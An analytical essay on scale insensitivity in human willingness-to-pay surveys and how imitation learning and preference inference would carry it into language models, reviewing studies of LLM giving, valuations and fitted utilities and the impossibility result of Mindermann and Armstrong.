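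That answer implies paying ten times as much to prevent ten times as many deaths, which would be consistent if taken alone. But people gave a similar figure when asked about the whole device, so the same device was worth about ten times as much to them under one wording as under the other. They seem to have chosen a sum that suited the importance of road deaths and given it regardless of the unit in the question.

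An older experiment that Baron cites shows the same habit. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to express the seriousness of various kinds of death as a ratio to a standard sum of money. The standard was $10,000 for some people and $1 million for others, but the ratios were the same.

Baron and Greene call their explanation prominence, and Baron later calls it importance. On this account, people answer from a sense of how important a *type* of good is, independent of any amount. This is close to the attitude reading, but Kahneman and colleagues suspect that there may be no stable preference for the survey to measure, whereas Baron thinks that people do have values for outcomes and that better questions could recover them. In one experiment, respondents chose the size of a cut in a government programme themselves before saying what they would pay to prevent it. The amounts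 they gave then depended more on the size of the cut, because having to produce that number made it harder to ignore.

These experiments don't completely rule out warm glow. The payments were hypothetical, and the test with the price per death would not detect a glow that depends on the type of cause but not on the sum given. However, such a glow would be hard to distinguish from an attitude.

### Faults in the question

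Carson, an economist who designs such surveys, denies that respondents generally ignore scale. Critics had claimed that almost nobody else had tested whether people asked about a larger amount of a good would pay more than a separate group asked about a smaller amount. He found over 30 studies in which they would, at the usual or slightly looser standards of statistical significance. In 19 of them, the good had substantial value to people who would never use it, and critics thought the surveys were least reliable for goods of this kind. Only a handful of studies failed to show a clear difference.

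He attributes the failures to small samples, poor survey design, doubts about whether the larger plan would be carried out, and settings such as shopping malls and telephone calls, where people don't give the questions close attention. The Vancouver survey, for example, reached groups of 66 to 78 people by telephone. Those who valued "environmental services" had little reason to suppose that these included the disaster plan that the interviewer described at length to another group. The median did fall, as expected, from $50 for disaster preparedness to $25 for rescue equipment alone, although Bishop reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

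People who care a great deal about scale can still offer the same amount, or even less, for a larger plan if they doubt it will work. In a Kentucky survey, respondents valued a plan to preserve all the state's horse farms less than a plan to preserve 75 percent of them, probably because they found the larger plan implausible. If someone thinks a plan to save 100 farms has a 90 percent chance of working and a plan to save 200 has a 45 percent chance, both plans save 90 farms on average, and equal offers are reasonable.

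Respondents may also see that a good can't be divided as the researcher assumes. If they are told that buying a habitat will protect two endangered species, they may reason that it will also protect the other three that live there. They are then paying for the same good as people who were told about all five.

And sometimes more is not better. Respondents in California valued two successive rises in the level of Mono Lake but put much less value on a further rise, evidently because they had read that it would topple many of the lake's famous limestone towers.

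On this reading, unlike the other two, a clearer and more believable question should restore sensitivity even if the issue and the respondent's role in paying for it stay the same. In one of Carson's examples, an early version of a survey about contaminated fish found no difference between a partial and a complete information programme, but a redesigned version that was easier to understand found one. Some other attempts to improve questions have been less successful. A panel of experts convened by the US government recommended asking people to say yes or no to a stated price, because this resembles ordinary buying and voting. But in a large survey on wilderness areas, Baron reports, yes-or-no answers implied only 34 percent more for 57 areas than for one, while people who named their own sums offered 57 percent more.

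The main reply to Carson is that his 30 studies show only that people pay at least a little more for a larger benefit. Kahneman and colleagues pick an example from his own work, on the risk from chlorinated drinking water. Between versions of the survey, the risk rose about 600-fold and the average payment rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If the relation is the same throughout the range, each tenfold increase in risk raised the payment by about 65 percent. The survey passes a test for sensitivity to scale, but a learner that estimated the value of safety from the smallest risk would get a figure per unit of risk about 150 times higher than one that used the largest.

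Carson answers that economic theory predicts the direction of the difference, not its size. Someone may reasonably care less about a second clean lake than about the first, and tests that require a particular size of response rest on extra assumptions about people's preferences. Kahneman and colleagues find this hard to believe when the sums are so small that income hardly limits them. They add that polluters would benefit if cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes really satisfied the public's wish for clean lakes.

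Showing the same person several quantities makes the dispute easier to resolve. Carson notes that people almost always offer more for larger quantities when they see them together. Critics reply that respondents can infer from the comparison what the researcher is interested in, and that someone who knows only that a larger number calls for a larger answer will pass the test. Researchers therefore need to check how much the answers change, and whether they are consistent when the question runs in the opposite direction.

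Researchers have since tried this with lives, asking 600 Americans about regulations whose cost would fall on the whole country. Some respondents saw regulations that would prolong 10, 100 and 1,000 lives and said what national cost would be tolerable. Others saw costs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion and said how many lives would justify them. In both versions, the answers generally changed less than tenfold for each tenfold change in the number shown, though in some groups they changed tenfold or more.

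These two results don't fit the idea that each additional life is valued less than the last. If it were, a tenfold cost would need more than ten times as many lives to justify it, but people asked for less than ten times as many. The implied value of a life therefore rose with the cost in the question, although it fell as the number of lives in the question rose. People underreacted to whichever number the researchers supplied. Baron and Greene had found a similar mismatch when they gave people a sum of money and asked for the matching risk. Warm glow is an unlikely cause, since nobody in the national version was making a personal gift. Misunderstanding is possible, but it would have to make people underreact to lives in one version and to dollars in the other.

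Carson is right that completely flat answers are avoidable, and some of the best-known examples are flat partly because the surveys were weak. In better surveys, answers still rise far too little with scale, and the attitude reading, or Baron's version of it, explains this best. It also accounts for flat ratings as well as flat sums of money, and for the preference for turtles over reptiles. Warm glow probably increases what people offer, and may add to the flatness where they see themselves as donors. No experiment has varied the respondent's role, the mental picture and the clarity of the question together, so how much each contributes to any given answer is unknown.

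| Reading | What the number on the form measures | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm glow | The satisfaction a person expects from their own act of paying or helping | Answers that are just as flat when the person gives nothing, for example when they only rate importance |
| Attitude | How strongly a person feels about the issue, translated into dollars | Sums that grow in step with the quantity in separate evaluation, when nothing draws attention to the number |
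| Survey artifact | The value of whatever the person believed the question offered, allowing for doubt that it would happen | Answers that barely rise in large, careful surveys whose respondents understand and believe the quantities |

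## What imitation learning copies, and what language models show

An imitator can learn to answer as the Atlanta shoppers did without any information about which of the three readings is true. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A successful imitator gives each possible answer to a question as often as people do.
2. When people value one quantity at a time, their answers hardly change with the quantity.
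3. So when the imitator values one quantity at a time, its answers hardly change with the quantity either.

The first premise follows from the fact that training scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of people offer $25 for a plan and 40 percent offer $100. A model that gives $25 a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or −0.67, on average. A model that gives $25 a probability of 0.9 scores −0.98. Any departure from people's proportions lowers the score, even one that would make the answers more sensible. The best possible imitator of the shoppers in the bird survey would therefore average $80, $78 and $88, as they did.

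This calculation does not use the reasons behind the answers. Suppose residents of three towns give identical answers to a questionnaire. In the first town people pay for the warm glow, in the second they express how strongly they feel about birds, and in the third they doubt that the larger plan would work. The training data are the same for all three towns, so the same training procedure produces the same model.

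Both premises are approximations. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) tested how well models simulate people's answers to a survey about energy choices. Their average accuracy was better than chance but too low for practical use, and the best model reached 77 percent. The second premise is too strong for well-designed surveys, where the sums do rise with the quantity, but much less than proportionally. An imitator of those answers would also give sums that rise too little.

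The argument also covers only questions about one quantity at a time, and a language model learns from much more than surveys. Hospital planners and charity analysts also write about numbers of lives, and they often multiply by the number of lives at stake. Since imitation matches people question by question, a good imitator would neglect scale when a prompt resembles a survey and multiply when it resembles a cost-effectiveness analysis.

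Some evidence suggests that models pick up graded values from human writing. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broad sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other features. The researchers estimate that in 86 to 92 percent of pairs, the model chose the life most people would choose. The amounts of income it gave up for a longer life or an easier job were within 50 percent of the human figures. The researchers had not yet published those figures when they tested the model, so it could not have copied them. However, the ages at death ranged only from 60 to 90, a much smaller spread than the hundredfold difference in the bird survey.

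### Predicting an answer and holding a value

A market researcher who knows the Atlanta data can predict that the next group of shoppers will offer about $88 on average to save 200,000 birds and still believe that 200,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as 2,000. Likewise, we can't tell from an imitator's flat answers how it would rank the outcomes. A model can hold a value in a fairly modest sense if it consistently chooses as if outcomes had that value, including in situations its training data did not cover.

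Suppose a model trained on the bird questionnaires has to decide which of two groups of ponds to cover with nets. One group kills 2,000 birds a year and the other 200,000, the cost is the same, and nobody in the training data ever faced such a choice. The model could extend the data in at least three ways:

- It could treat the average offers as the values of the outcomes. The larger rescue is then worth only $8 more, and under the noisy-choice rule, with β at 0.05 per dollar, the model would choose it about 60 percent of the time.
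- It could predict what the shoppers themselves would choose if they saw both options.
- It could follow other human writing, in which people generally prefer to save more animals when the cost is the same.

All three readings fit the questionnaires equally well. Which one is right matters once the model has to predict the shoppers' choice, because each implies that the shoppers wanted something different. Shoppers who had doubted the large plan might readily choose it once convinced it would work. Shoppers who wanted only the glow of paying would have little reason to care which ponds got the nets. This difference matters for a model that allocates a relief budget, though not for one used only on the questions in its data.

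Learning to reproduce people's words can also change a model's behaviour well beyond those words. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one belief about oneself, for example that one is incapable or unlovable. When asked about other things, such as how they would cope with a situation or explain an event, the models chose the answer that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable also replied "I don't know" to factual questions three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

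The size of the shift depended on the format of the training data. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, it was 22.0 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet. If values behave like these beliefs, a model trained to give flat answers as its own might neglect scale more widely than one trained on the same answers in a table of survey results. This is a conjecture, because the experiment concerned beliefs about the self, not the value of large numbers.

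### Gifts from sixteen models

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports ten experiments on charitable giving, with 51,955 usable responses from 16 models. In a typical prompt, the model had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. One experiment varied the number of children facing severe hunger in Mali from one to 3 million. The average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for 3 million.

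Gifts from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 fell steeply as the number of children grew, while those from IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B did not change. Across all the models, the number of children explained only about 6 percent of the variation in gifts.

The prompt gives the number of children *in need*, not the number the gift would help, and $3 buys the same food in a small famine as in a large one. The falling average therefore shows that the size of the surrounding problem affects the models' gifts. Research on people has found a similar pattern, in which saving a fixed number of lives seems less beneficial when more lives are at risk. The experiment doesn't measure how much the models value saving more children, so the falling average isn't evidence that they value 3 million lives less than one.

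Two other features of the design make the result hard to interpret. The prompt gave the single child a name, Amara, and an age, but described larger groups only by number, so going from one child to a group changed the description as well as the number of victims. The $5 limit also left little room for gifts to grow, since a model that gives $4 for one child cannot give $40 for ten. In another experiment, Granite gave close to the maximum whoever the victims were, so its gifts here may have stayed the same only because they had reached the limit.

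A further experiment compared one sick child with a group of eight. When the prompt gave only the number of children, gifts averaged $3.33 for one and $3.13 for eight. When it described each child in detail, including their names, looks and favourite activities, gifts averaged $3.598 and $3.594. Raiyan calls this perfect quantity neglect. The description affected the gifts more than the number of children did, but here too a few dollars may buy the same amount of treatment whether one child needs it or eight.

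In both experiments the prompt told the model to answer "naturally and honestly as a person would", so the gifts may show what the models predict a person would give rather than how the models would spend a relief budget of their own. When asked, the models correctly described one of the biases under study in 94.5 percent of cases. This was the *identifiable-victim effect*, people's tendency to give more to one named victim than to a large anonymous group. Yet reading about the effect before giving did not change the models' gifts to a named child, and it reduced their gifts to the anonymous group.

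Instructions about how to reason had a larger effect. Without such instructions, the models gave a named child 17 cents more than an anonymous group. Asking them to think step by step about the situation and the donation's impact widened the gap to 42 cents. Asking them to consider lives saved per dollar and total welfare eliminated the gap, with averages of $3.15 for the child and $3.23 for the group. An imitator that had learned several human ways of thinking about charity, and used the one that best fit the prompt, would behave roughly this way.

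### Advice on a larger plan

A proper test of scale has to vary what the money achieves. Alexander and Kling (*Validity Without Ground Truth*, 2026) did this with a published survey about water quality in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. They asked six models to advise a household whether to vote for a clean-up policy that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. They asked about each price separately, ten times, to estimate the price at which a model's votes would split evenly.

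Some older models recommended the same vote at almost any price. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended "yes" in all 600 of its first answers, including those where a household earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, recommended "no" more often as the price rose, and they passed every test of scale that Alexander and Kling could score.

Like the tests in the dispute over human surveys, however, these tests check the direction of the response but not its size. The table shows estimates of the annual value of a one-level improvement in water quality to a household with an income of $75,000. The human figures are approximate because respondents' own watersheds varied in size.

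| | Own watershed | Another watershed of the same size | Whole region, about 25 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
| Human respondents | $316 | $165 | $300 |

Households may reasonably care most about the water near their home, so the region need not be worth 25 times as much as one watershed. But Sonnet 5 valued one other watershed at $462 on its own (second column), while adding all the other watersheds in the region to the household's own raised the value by only $308 (the increase from the first column to the third). For Terra the figures were $925 and $443. Limited income and declining interest in more clean rivers could explain part of this, but the added area is about 24 times the size of one watershed. The pattern closely resembles the embedding effects in the Vancouver survey, where respondents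 valued a good much more alone than as part of a larger package.

For two stricter clean-up standards, Sonnet 5's estimated value was slightly lower for the region than for the household's own watershed, though the differences could be due to chance. So the newest models respond to scale in some comparisons and hardly at all in others.

At this income, the models' values were also much higher than people's, averaging about four times as high for Sonnet 5 and about six times for Terra. Models that simply reproduced survey answers should have come much closer. Alexander and Kling suggest that a model could pass their tests with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance, and that models may have learned from the research literature what the tests check for.

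### Rating outcomes alone and together

The clearest evidence that context affects sensitivity to scale comes from a study of money. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how they would feel about winning or losing sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The researchers fitted the ratings with a power function, in which the strength of feeling about a sum *x* is

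β·*x*^ρ.

Here β sets the overall strength, and the exponent ρ sets the sensitivity to scale. A sum ten times as large gets a rating ten times as strong if ρ is 1, while all sums get the same rating if ρ is 0. The last column of the table lists the effect of a tenfold larger sum for each exponent.

| How the models rated the sums | Exponent ρ | Strength of feeling about a tenfold larger sum |
|---|---|---|
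| Each sum alone, nine models with later training | 0.01 to 0.37 | 1.02 to 2.3 times |
| Each sum alone, the two models tested in every condition | about 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| One at a time with earlier ratings in view, same two models | about 0.34 to 0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times |
| All sums together, same two models | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times |

The same models therefore gave ratings that barely varied with the sum in separate evaluation but were nearly proportional to it in joint evaluation. The pattern held when Marks and Vollberg replaced the sums with changes in a share price.

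People's judgments also change when they can compare options, and the explanation may be similar. A prompt that shows only £2 doesn't indicate whether £2 is a large or a small sum in this task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £2 or less at about three quarters of the maximum on average, which left little room to rate larger wins higher. When the prompt shows the whole list, a model can spread its ratings across the scale. Proportional ratings in joint evaluation may then show only that the model is responding to the range of the numbers, much as a survey respondent might infer from several quantities what the researcher wants to know.

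Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a sure sum and a gamble, and most choices followed the average payoff. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure sum, and at most 10 percent of the time when it was lower. These five included GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, the two in the lower rows of the table. Both had given £1 and £10 almost the same rating when rating them separately, but they chose as though the difference mattered. The stakes were small sums of money, though, and models have plenty of practice in calculating average payoffs.

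Seeing two causes together does not always lead models to give more weight to the number of people affected. Raiyan also asked models to divide $5 between a named child, Rokia, and a fund for a food crisis affecting millions, with the option of keeping some. When each prompt presented only one cause, Rokia received only 16 cents more than the anonymous victims. When models divided the money between the two, she received $2.47 and the fund $1.28. Raiyan concludes from other comparisons that joint evaluation weakens the preference for the named child, but this division hardly suggests that seeing both causes made the models consider how many people each would help.

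The length of an option's description can also affect how much a model values it. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates what models would pay for hotel features from the choices they make. A longer description of a harbour view nearly doubled the view's estimated value for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. If descriptions of victims have similar effects, a paragraph about one child could easily outweigh a statistic about a million victims.

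### What a logarithmic utility implies

Paired choices offer another way to measure what models value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they preferred, reversing the order of the options to cancel any bias towards the first or second. They then assigned each outcome a utility, so that the larger the difference between two utilities, the more reliably the model preferred the outcome with the higher one.

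Some of the outcomes were quantities of the same good, such as different numbers of lives saved in one country. For these, the utilities often followed the curve

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the quantity and *a* and *b* are constants for each kind of good. On this curve, more is always better when *a* is positive, so the utilities are not flat. But every tenfold increase adds the same amount, *a* ln 10. Saving 10 lives instead of 1 is therefore as large an improvement as saving 1 million instead of 100,000, though the first step saves 9 more people and the second 900,000 more.

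The consequences become clearer when an agent has to choose under uncertainty. Suppose it maximises expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. It can save 1,000 people for certain, or take an even chance of saving 1,000,000 people or 1 person. Since ln 1 = 0 and ln 1,000,000 = 2 ln 1,000, the gamble has an expected utility of

½(*a* ln 1,000,000 + *b*) + ½(*a* ln 1 + *b*) = *a* ln 1,000 + *b*,

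which is exactly the utility of saving 1,000 people for certain. The agent would be indifferent, although the gamble saves about 500,000 people on average. With 1,001 people on the safe side, it would refuse the gamble. In general, an even chance of saving *M* or *N* people is worth the same as saving √(*MN*) for certain.

The curve breaks down at zero, where the logarithm is minus infinity. This agent would therefore rather save one person for certain than accept even the smallest risk of saving nobody in an attempt to save a million. At best, the curve summarises the range of quantities tested.

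It is less certain that a model with such a curve would turn down the gamble, because choices between sure outcomes reveal only their order. A model that always prefers to save more people could value lives logarithmically or in direct proportion, since both rules rank the outcomes the same way. The method infers the spacing between utilities from how inconsistent the choices are. Suppose a model chooses 100 lives over 10, and 1,000 over 100, each in 95 percent of prompts. If its choices are equally noisy at each quantity, the method spaces the three outcomes equally, which produces a logarithmic curve. But the model may simply find both pairs equally easy to tell apart, because in each pair one number is ten times the other.

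Gambles can help settle the matter, but the evidence so far is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities that models gave to lotteries with the average utilities of the possible results, and found a closer match in more capable models. This supports reading the utilities as more than a ranking. However, they did not report offering the gamble between 1,000,000 lives and 1. In Marks and Vollberg's gambles over small sums, several models came close to maximising the average amount of money. With logarithmic utility for winnings, an even chance of £10 or £1 would have been worth only about £3.16, compared with its average payoff of £5.50. The same models might treat lives differently, but the curve alone cannot show that they do.

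### From fitted utilities to behaviour

If models held stable values for outcomes, their fitted utilities should stay similar when the task changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested this by asking five models to make the same kinds of paired choices with no particular task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings from different tasks, where 1 means an identical order.

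The details were much less stable. On average across models, 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and outcomes involving human lives and animals were among the least stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio of their utilities across tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. The value of a human life relative to a large sum of money nearly doubled between tasks. A model may therefore reliably prefer saving lives to receiving money without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other, and a learner would need that rate to infer how much scale matters.

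The utilities also predict how models act less well than one might expect. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted new paired choices with 94 percent accuracy. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told them that if a text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people of one nationality. Independent judges preferred the texts written for highly ranked outcomes over those for low-ranked ones only 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to make an effort produced the better text 76.8 percent of the time, so the models had room to improve.

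A model may have preferences that don't affect its effort, just as a conscientious doctor can dislike one patient and admire another but treat both with equal care. For the question of scale, it matters more whether utilities predict which outcome a model chooses or recommends. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and the requests they refused.

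The match was poorer in economic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to a separate set of questions and uses them to predict the final round of each game, where planning ahead no longer matters. The models earned more for themselves than their answers implied, and they often left the environment in a worse state.

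Other evidence suggests that models' preferences do carry over into action. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to perform. The models showed stable preferences, such as for well-written prompts, and more capable models showed stronger and more coherent ones. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60 percent of open-ended questions. Still, we cannot infer from stable preferences between tasks or paintings how a model would weigh 2,000 lives against 200,000.

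### The effect of later training

These experiments do not isolate imitation. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, which produces a *base model*. They then usually train it further on instructions, human ratings of its answers and problems with checkable solutions. An assistant's response to a question about 200,000 birds reflects all these stages. Later training may teach a model to multiply by the number of birds where people do not, or reward the sympathetic tone that raters like.

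The few tests of base models suggest that at least some of the flatness comes from imitation. Marks and Vollberg had earlier data from a base version of Llama 3.1 405B. When it rated sums of money separately, its exponent was about 0.07, so a tenfold larger sum raised the rated strength of feeling by only about 17 percent. They treat the result as preliminary because the prompts differed slightly from those in the main study and the provider withdrew the model before they could test it again. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training text is also why the utilities of large models resemble one another.

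Raiyan compared base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 on their preference for a named victim, but not on their response to scale. The measure was the difference between the average gifts to a named child and to an anonymous group, divided by the spread of the answers. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.47 in the base version to 1.38 in the instruction-trained version, which Raiyan takes as evidence that instruction training amplifies the bias. But most of the increase came from more uniform answers. The base version gave the named child $0.86 more than the group, and the instruction-trained version gave $0.99 more.

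A cleaner test could use the method that Wu and colleagues applied to beliefs. Researchers would train one copy of a base model on answers that stay flat as the number of victims grows, and another copy on answers that rise in proportion. Both copies would then choose between rescues of different sizes, in a format neither had seen in training. If the first copy chose the larger rescue less reliably than the second, imitating flat answers would have changed how the model chooses between outcomes.

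## What preference inference concludes under each reading

A learner that infers the Atlanta shoppers' values, rather than copying their answers, has to assume how what people value relates to the sum they write down. The bird figures can illustrate how much the learner's conclusions depend on that assumption, although they aren't a sound basis for policy. Suppose a learner must choose between two plans that cost the same, one with two separate programmes that save 2,000 birds each and the other with a single programme that saves 200,000.

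### One set of answers, several conclusions

Suppose first that the answers are prices for outcomes, so that each sum equals the outcome value of the birds saved. The learner might fit the kind of power curve that Marks and Vollberg fitted to language models' ratings of money,

V(*N*) = *k*·*N*^ρ,

where *N* is the number of birds, *k* is the value of saving one bird, and ρ again measures sensitivity to scale. Dividing the average for 200,000 birds by the average for 2,000 removes *k* and leaves 88/80 = 100^ρ. So ρ is ln 1.1 / ln 100, or about 0.02, and *k* is about $68. On this curve the first bird is worth $68 and the next 199,999 are worth about $20 between them. The two small programmes are worth $160 and the large one $88, so the learner chooses the small ones and lets 196,000 more birds drown.

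This conclusion assumes *additivity*, meaning that two programmes together are worth the sum of their separate values. A system that scores projects one at a time and adds up the scores makes this assumption, perhaps without its designers noticing. The assumption gives odd results here, since splitting the large programme into a hundred small ones would raise its value from $88 to $8,000 without saving any more birds. If the curve applies to the total number of birds instead, the 4,000 birds saved by the small programmes are together worth about $81, and the large programme is worth more. The embedding effects in the Vancouver survey are also evidence against additivity.

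If each answer is instead a fixed warm glow of $79.92 plus a constant value per bird, that value is about $0.00004. If the learner leaves out the glow, the large programme is worth $8.08 and the two small ones $0.16 together, so it chooses the large one. If it counts the glow once per programme, the totals return to $88 and $160, and it chooses the two small ones.

Both formulas match the two end points exactly. For the middle group, asked about 20,000 birds, the first predicts $84 and the second $81. The actual average was $78, with a standard error of about $8, so these predictions are too close to tell the formulas apart. A question about two million birds would be more useful, because the first formula predicts $92 and the second $161.

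Under the attitude reading, the number of birds in the question has no effect on the amount a household offers. A household is equally likely to write $80 whether it values 200,000 birds a hundred times as much as 2,000 or exactly the same, so by Bayes' rule the survey doesn't change what the learner believes about how value depends on quantity. The learner can still infer how people rank causes. If people offer $80 for waterfowl and $20 for lizards, they probably feel more strongly about waterfowl, though the ranking may change when they see the causes side by side.

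On the survey-artifact reading, people were valuing an outcome, but not the number of birds stated in the question. If they all pictured "some birds", the three versions of the questionnaire measured the same thing, and the pooled average of about $82 is an estimate of what those birds were worth to them. That is about 4 cents a bird if people had 2,000 in mind, and 0.04 cents if they had 200,000 in mind. The percentages on the form may also have confused people. Someone who took "much less than 1%" to mean half a percent would have thought the largest plan, at "about 2%", was only four times the size of the smallest. The learner needs better questions, including one about what respondents believed the plan would achieve.

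| What the sums are taken to be | Two programmes saving 2,000 birds each | One programme saving 200,000 birds | The learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices for outcomes, added across programmes | $160 | $88 | The two small ones |
| Warm glow plus a constant value per bird, with the glow set aside | $0.16 | $8.08 | The large one |
| Expressions of attitude | No information about quantity | No information about quantity | Whatever it would have chosen without the survey |
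| Prices for "some birds" | Unknown | Unknown | None until it has better questions |

The first two rows depend on an $8 gap between two averages. The standard error of that gap is about $15, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −$21 to $37. The value of the large programme in the second row has almost the same range. A line through only the first two groups would imply that each rescued bird makes the household slightly worse off. The averages that Desvousges and colleagues estimated with their statistical models give different figures again.

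| Averages for 2,000 and 200,000 birds | ρ, if the sums are prices | Warm glow, if the rest is a constant value per bird | Value of saving 200,000 birds without the glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: $80 and $88 | 0.02 | $79.92 | $8.08 |
| Linear model: $59 and $71 | 0.04 | $58.88 | $12.12 |
| Logarithmic model: $81 and $123 | 0.09 | $80.58 | $42.42 |

The value of a bird is therefore very uncertain, but the choice under the price reading is less so. Under that reading, the learner chooses the large programme only if it is worth more than twice as much as a small one, which requires ρ to exceed 0.15. Given the sampling error in the raw averages, ρ is between roughly −0.06 and 0.10. A bigger survey of the same kind would narrow that range, but the learner still couldn't determine from it whether the sums were prices.

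### Why behaviour does not fix the split

The difficulty is not peculiar to surveys. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two parts. The reward function *R* contains what the person wants. The *planner* *p* is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including skill, habit, confusion and bias. Together they produce a *policy* π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation:

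*p*(*R*) = π.

Mindermann and Armstrong consider the easiest case for the learner, in which it already knows the person's policy π completely and can predict everything they will do. They prove that even then it can't work out the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. A shopper who wants every bird in the flyway to drown, but whose planner produces the answer "$80" whatever the reward function, therefore fits the questionnaire data as well as a shopper who loves birds.

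Few people would take that planner seriously, but two more plausible descriptions of the shoppers raise the same problem:

- **Flat values, sound reasoning.** Saving *N* birds is worth 68·*N*^0.02 dollars to the household, which reports that value accurately.
- **Linear values, flat reporting.** Each bird is worth 4 cents to the household, which turns a value of *V* dollars into an answer of 68·(*V*/0.04)^0.02 dollars.

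In the second description *V*/0.04 is *N*, so both give the same answer for every number of birds. Asking about two million birds might show that the curve is wrong, but a new curve would fit into either description equally well. The 4 cents is also arbitrary, because using any other positive figure in both places would leave the answers unchanged. Observing a fully rational agent in many environments can remove other ambiguities about its reward function, but not this one, which comes from not knowing how rational the agent is.

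The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which tiny angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, and a physicist can make the same predictions with either. But an AI system that acts on the preferences it infers may act very differently depending on which description it adopts. With additive scoring, a system that adopts the first description saves 4,000 birds, and one that adopts the second saves 200,000. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the maximum possible.

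### Why simplicity does not repair it

Physicists reject the angels because general relativity is simpler without them. Perhaps a learner could likewise choose the simplest planner and reward function that fit. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must generate the policy when the program applies *p* to *R*, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because each needs only the policy and a line or two of extra code:

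- The person wants nothing, and the planner carries out the policy anyway.
- The person wants only to do what the policy prescribes, and always succeeds.
- The person wants only to avoid what the policy prescribes, and always makes the worst choice by that standard.

Applied to the survey, the second pair describes shoppers who value writing "$80" for its own sake.

We can also put a minus sign in front of the correct reward function and have the planner reverse the sign again before using it. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish people who want birds to live from people who want them dead and consistently act against their own wishes.

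It also offers little help in choosing between the two descriptions of the shoppers. Both contain the same curve, one in the values and the other in the reporting. If anything, flat values with sound reasoning take slightly less code, because accurate reporting needs no formula. A learner that treated this difference in length as evidence would conclude that the shoppers hardly care whether 2,000 birds drown or 200,000.

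The weakest step in the argument is Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture that a sensible account of a person is *more* complex than the absurd ones. Their reason is that a sensible account has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But if real wants and biases produce what people do, describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, even if that description is complex. Simplicity would then not count against the sensible account, although the pair with reversed signs would still be about as simple.

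In a report published by NIPS (2018), one referee called the complexity assumption strong and said the submitted version had not justified it. The referee later found the explanation convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little novelty in the impossibility result that leaves out simplicity, because it closely follows Everitt and colleagues. The two descriptions of the shoppers don't depend on the conjecture, since anyone can check that they give the same answers.

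### What a learner can add

Mindermann and Armstrong leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People judge what others want all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. The paper calls these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For the bird survey, a learner might assume that hardly anyone wants more birds to drown, which rules out the pair with reversed signs. It might also assume that people report their values more faithfully when they see two quantities side by side than when they see only one.

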